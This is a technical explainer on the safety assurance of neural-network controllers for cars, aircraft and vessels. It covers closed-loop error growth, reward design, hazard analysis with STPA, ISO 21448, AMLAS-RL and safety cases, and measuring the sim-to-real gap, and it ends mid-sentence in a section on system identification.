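# Assuring learned controllers that steer cars, aircraft and vessels

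## What a learned vehicle controller is and why ordinary software checks fall short

A controller is the part of a vehicle that turns measurements into commands. In a conventional autopilot, engineers write the controller themselves. They choose the equations, tune a few gains and can say what each gain is for. A learned controller, or policy, is usually a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear steps in between. Training adjusts the numbers in that chain, called weights, until the outputs score well in a simulator or match recorded driving. Learned controllers now run on real cars, small aircraft and boats, mostly in research and driver assistance.

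A policy's commands change its later inputs, so assessors judging its safety can't evaluate its errors one at a time. They also can't apply the usual checks on safety-critical software, because no document describes the policy's behaviour in a form those checks can use.

### Three policies and their vehicles

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes a car policy from comma.ai, a driver-assistance company. The policy takes images from two cameras over the last two seconds and outputs two numbers, the curvature the car should follow and the acceleration it should have.

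Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, flew a 3.8 kg tailless drone with a learned policy. The drone has one hinged surface on each wing. Moving the two surfaces together pitches the nose, as an elevator would, and moving them in opposite directions rolls the aircraft, as ailerons would. Fifty times a second, the policy takes in airspeed, rotation rates, roll and pitch errors and a few other measurements, with a short history of each, and sets the deflection of both surfaces.

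In *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID*, Sheltraw, Lazouski and colleagues (2026) ran a policy on a boat about a metre long. The policy sets the thrust of the boat's two propellers and steers by making one push harder than the other.

In all three cases the policy and the vehicle form a closed loop, because each command moves the vehicle, the movement changes the next measurements, and the next command depends on those measurements.

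A policy also has an operating domain, the stated conditions in which it may act. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested a policy outside its domain. They had the lane-keeping model of openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, drive turns at junctions, which it was not designed to do. It passed 19%, 11% and 3% of the turns on three simulators. These results show that a claim about a policy is incomplete unless it states the conditions, but they are not evidence against the model as a lane keeper.

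The boat trials show the sim-to-real gap, the difference between behaviour in simulation and in reality. Sheltraw and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator whose physical parameters they had fitted to four recorded manoeuvres in sequence, and another in a simulator fitted to a single zigzag. The two policies earned comparable rewards in training, so those scores did not predict how differently they would perform on a river. In calm weather, the first strayed from its path by 0.42 m on average and the second by 2.9 m, after missing a turn.

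It can also be hard to tell which part of a system caused a failure in the field. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes early flights in which a small aircraft steered towards a moving one that it had to keep in view. A miss could have come from the controller or from poor perception. Flying against a virtual target ruled out poor perception, and the controller then flew much as it had in simulation.

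### Where in the chain of control a policy acts

The drone policy commands actuator positions directly. So does the policy in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022), which set the elevator, ailerons and rudder of a simulated Cessna Citation business jet 100 times a second. One level up, a policy commands a force, a rotation rate or an attitude (the vehicle's orientation), and a separate system sets the actuators. The vessel policy in *Cross-Platform Control for Autonomous Surface Vehicles via Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) outputs a forward force, a sideways force and a turning moment, each as a fraction of the vessel's maximum, and a conventional allocation scheme divides them among the actuators. At the next level, a policy commands heading and speed or, on the road, curvature and acceleration. At the highest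 level, it outputs a path. The policy in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) outputs a trajectory, which a low-level controller converts into control actions. The controller applies only the first action, and the policy then outputs a new trajectory.

An inner loop is the conventional fast controller beneath a policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bøhn, Coates and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual small-aircraft autopilot as having inner loops that keep the aircraft stable and outer layers that plan and guide. The inner loop compensates for gusts, sluggish servos and small differences between vehicles before the policy has to deal with them. A policy that sets the control surfaces directly must handle all of these itself, though it can use more of the vehicle's agility.

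Assurance evidence has to cover the inner loop as well as the policy. When Gao and colleagues changed the path-tracking controller under one of their policies on one simulator, the policy passed half as many turns, although its weights were unchanged. The inner loop used in training should therefore match the one on the vehicle, and engineers can check this with ordinary tests. *AirGym* (2025), which describes a training platform for drones, reports a test that gave identical inputs to the PX4 autopilot's attitude and rate controllers and to the platform's copies of them. The outputs never differed by more than a few millionths.

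### How training produces a policy

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, mostly in a simulator, because early attempts on a real vehicle would wreck it. The designer writes a reward function that scores each moment, and an algorithm adjusts the policy $\pi$ to make the expected total, $J(\pi)$, as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\right]$$

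Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. The drone policy earned points for each moment that roll and pitch were within 3° of their targets, and further points for low rates of change. Rewards are hard to design well. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) report that large penalties near obstacles kept a simulated ship away from its berth, because the quay is itself an obstacle, until the designers added a reward for closing the distance. Their reward also leaves out the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, so training does not favour obeying them. Because the objective is an average, a policy can score very well and still fail badly on rare occasions.

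Imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the policy until its commands match the expert's in the recorded situations. This takes little compute and needs no simulator. When the policy drives, however, its own commands affect which situations it meets, so *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) treats a low error on held-out recordings as necessary but insufficient evidence of driving ability. The DAgger method lets the current policy drive, has a teacher label the states it reaches with the right command, and retrains the policy on the enlarged data. Reinforcement learning also trains on the policy's own states, but it typically takes orders of magnitude more interaction than supervised learning, according to *OPTED* (2026). If the policy works from camera images, each step of that interaction requires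 rendering a scene.

### Why small errors matter in a closed loop

An open-loop test feeds a policy recorded inputs and compares its outputs with what the human driver did. A one-degree steering error does not affect the next input, because that frame also comes from the human's drive. In a closed loop, the same error turns the car slightly, so the next image shows the road at an angle, and the policy has to correct its course from a view that may be rare in its training data.

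A learned policy's mistakes can add up quickly if it does not recover from them. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the reasoning behind a bound that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps and never recovers after its first mistake. That mistake falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$ and spoils that step and all later ones, $H-t+1$ in total. For small $\epsilon H$, the expected loss is about $\epsilon H^2/2$. With one mistake in 10,000 steps and a drive of 1,000 steps, this policy spoils about 48 steps on average, compared with 0.1 for a policy that recovers instantly. Doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the loss for the policy that never recovers.

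Steering angles and thrusts are continuous, so a learned command is nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in execution can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, even for vehicles that settle by themselves after a disturbance. The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations, where the expert's corrections for one destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both systems, but it would not match the demonstrations.

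The theorem describes a worst case and applies to smooth, deterministic policies that learn from recordings alone. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) finds that adding noise while the expert acts is a practical way to get that variety. Exponential growth is therefore not certain for a given vehicle and policy, but developers still need to rule it out.

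Current driving models show this effect. Gao and colleagues tested six of them on turns. The four with open-loop scores produced successful plans in 86 to 95% of cases under a strict rule. In closed-loop simulation, under a more lenient rule, the six passed an average of 36% of turns. Pass rates depended partly on the simulator, since models did best on the one their developers had used, but two further experiments suggest that feedback in the loop also contributed to the failures. Turning the car by 4° at the entrance to a junction made three policies fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, while shifting it sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than 2°, corrected about half of the failed turns they tried. The same rotation with a random sign corrected almost none.

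Errors can also oscillate. On the first flights of the drone policy, the nose swung up and down so strongly that Bøhn and colleagues had to halve the policy's outputs to keep the aircraft in the air. The simulator had shown no such swing. They first suspected that it overstated the aircraft's natural damping, but cutting that parameter to a tenth brought only a modest improvement. The main cause was delay. By the time a command takes effect, the nose has already moved, so the command overshoots and the policy issues an opposite command that is also late. Similar oscillations appeared in simulation when they lengthened the delay for a policy trained with about 10 ms, and a policy trained with 100 ms flew almost without them. Checking the network one input at a time would have missed this fault, because it lay in the timing between policy and aircraft.

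### What software assurance assumes

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires engineers to state each behaviour as a requirement, trace every requirement to the code that implements it and every piece of code back to a requirement, and test against the requirements. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have executed. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test or to a function nobody asked for. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explains where this process fails for a neural network.

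Ordinary software checks first fall short at the requirements. Engineers can still require that a ship keep clear of the quay, but the controller learns the detailed behaviour from data or rewards, so they can't trace that requirement to a specific part of the software. The docking network of Gjærum and colleagues has nine inputs, two hidden layers of 400 units and five outputs, with about 166,000 adjustable numbers in total. The penalty for nearing an obstacle helped to set all of these numbers, and no subset of them is the obstacle-avoidance function. Gjærum and colleagues fitted a tree of simple linear formulas to the network to show which inputs drive each command. This helps a developer or a mariner, but the tree only approximates the network, and a large tree is hard to read.

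An engineer debugging conventional code would look for the line responsible for a fault. In the drone flights, the aircraft rolled more slowly to the left than to the right, and Bøhn and colleagues traced this bias to the simulator used in training. It modeled too much propeller torque, so the controller had learned to correct for a force that was mostly absent in flight. They retrained the controller without the simulated torque and flew again.

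Structural coverage, by contrast, fails because it is too easy to achieve. In conventional code, a branch for low airspeed runs only when a test supplies low airspeed, but a network performs the same arithmetic on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every neuron contributes to every calculation, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. The coverage figure therefore doesn't indicate which situations the tests included.

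Some traditional software checks still apply. The program that executes the network is ordinary software, and engineers can verify that the network produces the same outputs on the on-board computer as on the machine that trained it. An industry report that Bezzecchi and colleagues cite concluded only that traditional methods are insufficient on their own.

### Fixed policies and policies that keep learning

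The policies discussed here have weights that stay fixed in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration calls such systems "learned", as opposed to "learning", and its first approvals will focus on them. A policy with fixed weights can still give different commands for identical readings if it keeps a memory of what came before. The vessel policy of Jiang and colleagues, for example, uses a memory of recent commands and movements to estimate how the hull responds. Without retraining, it controlled two vessels, of 22 kg and 5 kg, with an average position error of 4 cm. When they froze that estimate at its average value in simulation, the error more than doubled. Tests of such a policy therefore have to vary the history as well as the present state.

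A policy that updates its weights in service is harder to assure, because each update changes the function on which earlier evidence was gathered. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) recounts NASA and Boeing's flights of a modified F-15 from 2006 to 2008, in which a network adjusted itself in the air while the crew simulated damage and faults. The network improved pitch control under structural damage. With failed control surfaces, the results ranged from slightly better pitch response to occasional rolling oscillations between pilot and aircraft. Fast learning adds to the risk because it makes the controller react very strongly to error, which can drive actuators to their limits and excite motions that the design model omits. Later refinements to the learning rule improved the results, and in 2009 NASA began a follow-on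 project with verification of adaptive controllers as an explicit aim. Flight research has continued, and *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a flight test of control laws that adapt online by reinforcement learning, on an aircraft in the class covered by Europe's rules for large aeroplanes.

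## Setting safety requirements and planning the safety case

Engineers can't trace a safety requirement to one part of a neural network, so they set requirements on how the vehicle behaves while the policy controls it. They state the operating domain, list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them, and look for commands that could create each hazard. They then write measurable requirements and draft the argument that tests and proofs must support. They do this before testing because a team that has already seen the results can choose thresholds that its policy meets.

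### Operating domain, losses and hazards

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure to control a system rather than as a chain of component failures. This suits learned controllers, which can cause an accident while every component works. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies STPA to a hypothetical flight test in which a neural controller flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead. A safety filter changes the controller's commands only as much as needed to keep the wingman a minimum distance from the lead and inside a geofence, the boundary of the permitted airspace. A safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

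The operating domain is narrow. Both aircraft fly by day, in weather clear enough for visual flight, inside a test range and between two set altitudes. The lead flies a pre-planned manoeuvre, and the only other traffic nearby is a photo aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the pilots or the ground crew will notice if conditions leave these limits. That is plausible when a control room is watching, but a vehicle without a crew would need a separate requirement to detect that it has left its domain.

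The analysis covers five losses: death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. Six hazards could lead to these losses. The aircraft could come too close to another aircraft or the ground, lose control, leave the allowed airspace, manoeuvre hard enough to harm the pilot or the structure, fail to keep its data, or fail to carry out the planned operations. Negating each hazard gives a constraint, such as that the aircraft shall not leave the allowed airspace. Losing data is a hazard here because the purpose of the flight is to collect it, so the list for a delivery drone would differ.

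*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) restates the usual rules for defining a hazard: it is a state of the whole system, it leads to a loss in some worst-case environment, and the system never has to enter it to do its job. Icing is not a hazard in this sense because it is a state of the environment. Flying near another aircraft isn't one either, since formation flight requires it, but breaking the minimum separation is.

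### Finding the unsafe control actions

Analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram showing which components command others and what information they get back. In the flight test, the policy sends pitch, roll, yaw and speed commands to the filter. The filter passes safe commands to a selector, which sends the aircraft either those commands or the pilot's. A separate monitor watches quantities such as airspeed and load, and gives control to the pilot when any of them exceeds its limit.

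For every command in the diagram, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe. The system might give it in the wrong context, fail to give it when needed, give it too early or too late, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. For each answer they look for causes and write a requirement against them. These are some of the results, in simplified form:

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
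|---|---|---|
| The policy commands a move that would break separation or cross the geofence | Training ignored the safety constraints | Penalise such moves in training, or train with a filter in place |
| The policy's command arrives too late | The policy is out of step with the filter and the aircraft | Run all three from the same clock |
| The filter issues an unsafe command | The lead's position report is wrong | Check reports against recent history and aircraft limits, and alert the pilot |
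| The filter issues no safe command | The crew switched it back on with the aircraft already too close | Check separation and warn the crew before they reactivate it |
| The pilot takes over too early and ends a safe test | The pilot doesn't know the filter's limits well | Brief the limits before every flight |

Only the first row concerns what the network has learned, so tests of the network alone would miss the other four. Hobbs and colleagues also found from the analysis that the design needed six more signals. It also needed a check before each run that the aircraft was far enough from the lead and the geofence for the filter to prevent a violation.

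Some limits are soft, meaning a short breach may be harmless but a long one raises the risk. For example, within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman's nose should stay at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. The policy learns these limits through training penalties, but the filter does not enforce them. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require that the safety pilot know the filter will not enforce these limits and judge when to step in.

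Many of their requirements are not yet measurable. One is "reasonable tolerance for small delays" in the lead's position reports, which two engineers could interpret very differently. Delay alone made Bøhn and colleagues' tailless drone oscillate, so a requirement like this needs a limit in milliseconds. Hobbs and colleagues likewise leave the acceptable rates of missed and needless filter interventions to be set at the design stage.

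STPA is harder when one policy flies a whole mission, because there is no separate "avoid the obstacle" command to examine. Senczyszyn and colleagues therefore divide the mission into phases. They trained a policy to fly a simulated delivery drone through a forest, then tested obstacle avoidance on its own. They looked for avoidance that came too late, was too weak, or happened when there was no obstacle. With one tree in the way, the drone got past it in every run in still air, 95% of runs in a wind of 4.5 m/s, 55% at 9 m/s and 40% at 18 m/s. Most failures came from avoidance commands of the wrong strength.

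The authors conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in training, but their results don't support this. They required the drone to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and it came closer than that even in still air. In slides from the previous year, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report that adding wind to the training raised success from 55% to 95%, but they don't say how close the drone came to obstacles under the retrained policy.

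### Hazards with no fault present

The simulated drone failed in the wind because its policy couldn't cope with the conditions, not because anything had broken. Two standards for road vehicles cover these two kinds of hazard separately. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or a software fault. It assumes that the intended function is itself safe. ISO 21448 drops that assumption and covers hazards from the intended function, under the term "safety of the intended functionality". Its introduction names machine learning as an area where such hazards matter (ISO, 2022).

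Under ISO 21448, a hazard of this kind begins with a functional insufficiency, which is either a gap in the specification or a limit on what the system can do. A triggering condition then exposes the insufficiency. In one of the standard's examples, the camera and brakes both work, but a car's emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. Harm follows only if someone is in danger, for example in a car close behind, and nobody can control the situation.

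Faults and insufficiencies need different remedies. A second computer can take over when the first one fails, but if both run the same policy on the same inputs, they produce the same bad command. For an insufficiency, ISO 21448 lists changes to the system (such as retraining a learned policy), restrictions on its function (such as narrowing its operating domain) and handing control to someone else. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep when they should be supervising.

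ISO 21448 also offers ways to set thresholds. A team can derive an acceptable accident rate per kilometre from traffic statistics. For lane keeping, it can compare an unwanted steering intervention with a side gust, which drivers can handle. The standard calls such a limit on risk an acceptance criterion. It calls the test result that supports the limit a validation target, such as no hazardous behaviour in a given number of driving hours. Test teams often use "acceptance criterion" to mean the pass condition of a trial instead, so a safety plan should define the term.

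ISO has marked the current (2022) edition of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* for revision. The Serbian standards institute ISS records that a study of the working draft for its successor began in July 2026.

### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides engineers in building a safety argument for a machine-learning component. It was designed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that steers by setting the speeds of its two wheels. Its energy lasts 250 timesteps, and in that time it has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting how long it spends in eight unsafe zones that could damage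 the goods.

Stage 1 sets the scope and assigns safety requirements to the learned component. The vehicle has three:

- SR1: it reaches the goal with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- SR2: it spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- SR3: it collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1 per mission.

The second limit comes from a hazard study, which found substantial risk to the goods after about 20 timesteps in total. The third limit reflects the danger to people who recover a damaged vehicle.

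Stage 2 translates these requirements into a form that the learning engineers can use. For an object detector, the translated requirements might set acceptable rates of missed objects and false alarms, which a team can check one image at a time. A policy's command is rarely safe or unsafe by itself, since a sharp turn may avoid one obstacle and lead towards another. Requirements on a policy therefore concern sequences of actions, and they overlap with the requirements on the whole vehicle. In the example, the policy controls everything the vehicle does, so Stage 2 leaves all three requirements unchanged.

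In Stage 3 of AMLAS-RL, data management, a simulator takes the place of the dataset. In supervised AMLAS, the criteria for a dataset are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For AMLAS-RL, Imrie and colleagues ask whether the simulated sensor inputs match those on the vehicle, whether the simulator reproduces real dynamics, whether training visits situations often enough, and whether the simulator covers the operating domain. The stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of datasets. An independent team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it.

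In Stage 4, the developers write the reward, train the policy and run their own tests. In Stage 5, the independent team carries out the verification plan. It ran 750 test missions, 250 of which began 0.2 to 0.3 m from the obstacle. It also ran 5,000 missions to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, and used a model checker to calculate the same quantities from that model.

| | Reached the goal | Average timesteps in unsafe zones | Collided |
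|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | at least 60% | no more than 20 (as a maximum) | at most 10% |
| Developers' tests | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, random starts | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues judge that the vehicle failed SR1 and SR2 when it started near the obstacle, and they advise returning to Stage 3. Stage 6 is therefore still only planned. It would place a successful policy in the full system and log the sequence of states before each error.

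These thresholds are far too weak for a real vehicle. A vehicle that made ten deliveries a day could have a collision every day and still meet SR3. In the developers' tests, about a third of missions reached neither the goal nor the obstacle, which means the vehicle ran out of energy. Running out of energy could itself be a loss for an aircraft. A limit in timesteps also has no physical meaning until someone fixes the length of a step in seconds. A real requirement would limit collisions per hour or per kilometre, based on how severe they could be.

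### Why the reward can't serve as the requirement

The delivery vehicle's reward pays for progress towards the goal, and charges 0.1 for each timestep in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. If we ignore discounting, the progress payments add up to the total distance gained, so a mission earns

$$G = \beta\,(D_0 - D_T) - 0.1\,N - 10\,C$$

Here $D_0$ and $D_T$ are the distances to the goal at the start and end, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, $N$ is the number of timesteps in unsafe zones, and $C$ is 1 if the vehicle collides and 0 otherwise.

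Under this reward, a policy can offset more collisions with less time in unsafe zones, but the requirements limit each separately. Suppose one policy collides on 5% of missions and averages 16 timesteps in unsafe zones, so its penalties average 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1. Another collides on 15% and averages 6 timesteps, so its penalties average 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1. If both make the same progress, they earn the same expected reward, but the second breaks SR3.

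The reward also omits energy. Training missions could last 500 timesteps, but the energy supply lasts only 250. A policy that took 400 timesteps to arrive would therefore earn as much for progress as one that took 100, even though it would fail SR1 every time. Senczyszyn and colleagues added a penalty for flying too near an obstacle after the forest drone made close passes. That should help in training, but a team still has to measure the smallest clearance in every test flight and compare it with 0.25 m.

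Someone other than the author should check both the reward and the formal requirements. In the paper by Imrie and colleagues, the printed reward subtracts collision penalties that are already negative, which would reward crashes. The printed model-checking formulas swap the codes for a collision and for reaching the goal, so one of them requires a collision on at least 60% of missions. The results suggest that these are only misprints, but either mistake in working code would reverse the requirement.

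### Drafting the argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision, is built around one. Its third edition added trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for cars that drive themselves without constant supervision, and that UL 4600 helps fill the gap.

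The scope of UL 4600, reproduced in GlobalSpec's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the developer's own staff can carry out the technical assessment, and the developer need not disclose the case to outsiders. Anyone relying on a statement of conformity should therefore ask to read the safety case.

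Teams can draft the argument before they have any results, leaving the evidence blank. A fragment for SR2 might read as follows, with the independent team's result filled in:

- Claim: within its operating domain, the delivery vehicle spends no more than 20 timesteps of any mission in unsafe zones.
- Argument: the random test missions represent the missions it will meet in use, and an independent team ran them.
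- Evidence: over 500 missions, it averaged 15.51 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- Possible defeater: an average below 20 doesn't stop individual missions from going over.

A defeater is a reason why the evidence might not support the claim, and this one is valid. If four missions in five spent 5 timesteps in unsafe zones and the fifth spent 60, the average would be 16 even though one mission exceeded 20. The team should count the missions that exceed 20 timesteps instead of averaging. It also has to either retrain the policy to handle starts near the obstacle, or exclude those starts from the operating domain and show that the vehicle never sets off from there. If the team had drafted the fragment before testing, it could have spotted the mismatch while planning its measurements.

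Safety case patterns are reusable templates that save teams from writing each argument from scratch. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two for vision-language-action (VLA) models, which drive from camera images and also take instructions in ordinary language. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that rejected every instruction would satisfy the first but be useless.

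The same instruction can be safe or dangerous depending on the traffic, so Yu and colleagues examine instructions in nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They extend the usual automotive hazard analysis to record what should happen when an instruction is safe. Obeying an instruction to reverse towards a pedestrian would be a hazard even with no fault in the system, and their safety case patterns give this hazard a clear place in the argument. However, the patterns don't set a safety threshold. The example case, for a model called SimLingo, uses the claim that the system is "sufficiently safe" and applies only to the CARLA simulator. AMLAS-RL's numbers are weak, but unlike this claim, they can be contradicted by a test.

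The US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA are considering a more general approach, which would use three "overarching properties" as a basis for approving software that existing standards don't fit. Intent means the defined behaviour matches what the stakeholders want. Correctness means the implementation matches the defined behaviour in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require does no unacceptable harm. For each property, engineers must support a set of premises with evidence, but they can choose the methods.

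*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies the properties to a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading, and a conventional system uses the estimates to steer. The paper assigns the overall system the highest assurance level because a failure could be catastrophic. Yet its main requirement is only that the system compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway, with no limit on the error. The paper's argument covers only networks trained by supervised learning, and it would need changes for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because such a policy usually has no single correct output to compare with.

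Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can identify which parts of a network are not needed to meet the requirements. Paul and colleagues therefore ask engineers to identify every way the network could contribute to a hazard, including a wrong answer on a normal image, and to write a requirement to address each one. Some of these requirements apply to other components. For example, the steering system must raise an alarm if the estimates from all three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row. The argument is incomplete if the list omits a failure, and Paul and colleagues accept that completeness is hard to prove. The alarm also depends on the networks making different mistakes. The network they studied had a squared error four to six times as large on night images as in other conditions, so darkness could affect all three networks at once. If their estimates were wrong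 in the same way, they would agree and the alarm would not sound.

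## Measuring how far the simulator differs from the vehicle

Most evidence about a learned controller comes from simulation, because a team can run thousands of simulated missions in the time one real trial takes. Those results apply to the real vehicle only where the simulator reproduces the behaviour relevant to the requirement being tested. A team therefore has to measure the difference between the simulator and the vehicle, called the sim-to-real gap, before it relies on simulated tests.

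### Where the gap comes from

Many simulators carry out commands instantly, but a real actuator responds after a delay, then moves gradually towards the commanded value, and often has a maximum rate. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) puts the time constant of the motors on very small drones at about 0.15 s, which means they complete 63% of a change in that time. Policies trained without this lag oscillate badly in flight.

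Rate limits are harder to notice. In *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surface Vehicle Control*, Batista, Aravecchia and colleagues (2025) tested a policy on a 1.35 m catamaran that collects floating waste. When a target was close and off to one side, the boat had to turn on the spot, and it overshot far more on the water than in simulation. The team couldn't tell from the field recordings whether the simulator had the drag, the inertia or the thrusters wrong. But the propellers sounded as if they were responding late, so the team checked the motor signal with an oscilloscope. A microcontroller was limiting how fast the command could change, and going from full reverse to full ahead took about two seconds. At that rate, a thrust command that swings back and forth once a second is distorted if it peaks above about a sixth of full thrust, so gentle trials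 would miss the limit. The team had not yet added the limit to their simulator to confirm that it explains the overshoot.

A simulator can also get the forces on the vehicle wrong. A tyre's sideways force grows as the tyre points further from its direction of travel, then peaks and falls as it starts to slide. The peak depends on friction, and a simulator with the wrong friction may show little error until the car skids. A wing's lift grows with its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, until the wing stalls. A model fitted to normal flight is unreliable near the stall. A boat has to accelerate some of the water around its hull, so it responds as if it were heavier, an effect called added mass. Waves, wind and current also move it. Batista and colleagues measured these disturbances by letting a boat drift without commands for eight minutes. It reached 0.34 m/s, about a fifth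 of its top speed.

Sensor errors can persist from one reading to the next, so independent random noise is often a poor model of them. Simulated camera images are also cleaner than real ones. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains that a network that locates a spacecraft in images makes larger errors on real images than on synthetic ones. An error bound calibrated on synthetic images is therefore too tight for real ones, which can undermine a safety margin without any sign in the output.

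Errors in sensing and motion can also compound. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved a policy from a simulator to a full-size Ford van. The policy had a perfect overhead map in training, but the van had to build one from a single forward camera. An incomplete map can lead the policy to give a poor command, which the van's different steering ratio and delay then distort further.

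Timing on the embedded computer varies too. Bøhn and colleagues imitated this by lengthening each 20 ms step of their drone simulation by a random amount averaging 1 to 4 ms. Finally, simulated traffic either replays recorded tracks, which don't react to the policy, or follows a model of how people drive. Engineers have to check that model by comparing statistics, such as how often real and simulated drivers make room for a merging car, because they can't check it with test manoeuvres.

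In ordinary road driving, camera images and other drivers are probably the largest causes of the difference between simulator and vehicle, because the tyres stay well below their limits. In an emergency swerve or on ice, tyre friction matters most. For small aircraft, the main causes are actuator delay and aerodynamics. For small boats, they are thruster response, drag, wind and current. This ranking is based on a few field trials, so a team should check it on its own vehicle.

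### What an unmodelled 100 ms delay does

A delay moves every steering correction later by the same time, which matters more for fast corrections than for slow ones. Engineers express the shift as an angle, counting one full swing of the steering as 360°. For a delay of $T$ seconds and a movement that repeats $f$ times a second, the lag is

$$\varphi = 360^\circ \times f \times T$$

A delay of 0.1 s at 1 Hz therefore adds 36°, or a tenth of a swing.

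The car's phase margin determines whether it can tolerate the unmodelled delay. This margin is the extra lag that would make corrections sustain an error instead of removing it. Engineers measure it at the crossover frequency, roughly the fastest rate at which the loop still corrects effectively. If the simulated steering loop has a crossover frequency of 1 Hz and a phase margin of 45°, the delay leaves the real car a margin of only 9°.

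By a common rule of thumb, a margin of 45° makes each swing after a disturbance about a fifth as large as the one before. With a margin of 9°, each swing is three quarters as large as the one before. The car weaves for about five seconds before the swings shrink to a twentieth of their original size, compared with one second in the simulator. A delay of 125 ms would reduce the margin to zero and the weaving would never stop, while with a longer delay the swings would grow.

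Delay reduces the phase margin more when a policy corrects faster. At 2 Hz, the same 100 ms adds 72° of phase lag, which is more than the whole margin. A simulator without the delay tends to reward quick corrections, so training in it can produce a policy that the delay destabilises. These figures are approximate and apply to small corrections around steady driving, because a neural network isn't a linear controller.

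### Identifying parameters and replaying commands

System identification means finding the simulator parameters that best reproduce recorded behaviour. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026), in *Race to Recovery*, did this for a 1:10-scale car whose policy recovers from skids. They measured what they could directly, including the mass, the dimensions and the steering stops. They then drove the car by hand, recorded the commands and the motion, and replayed the same commands in the simulator. A search algorithm adjusted the other 29 parameters, among them 21 tyre coefficients and two actuator lags, to minimise

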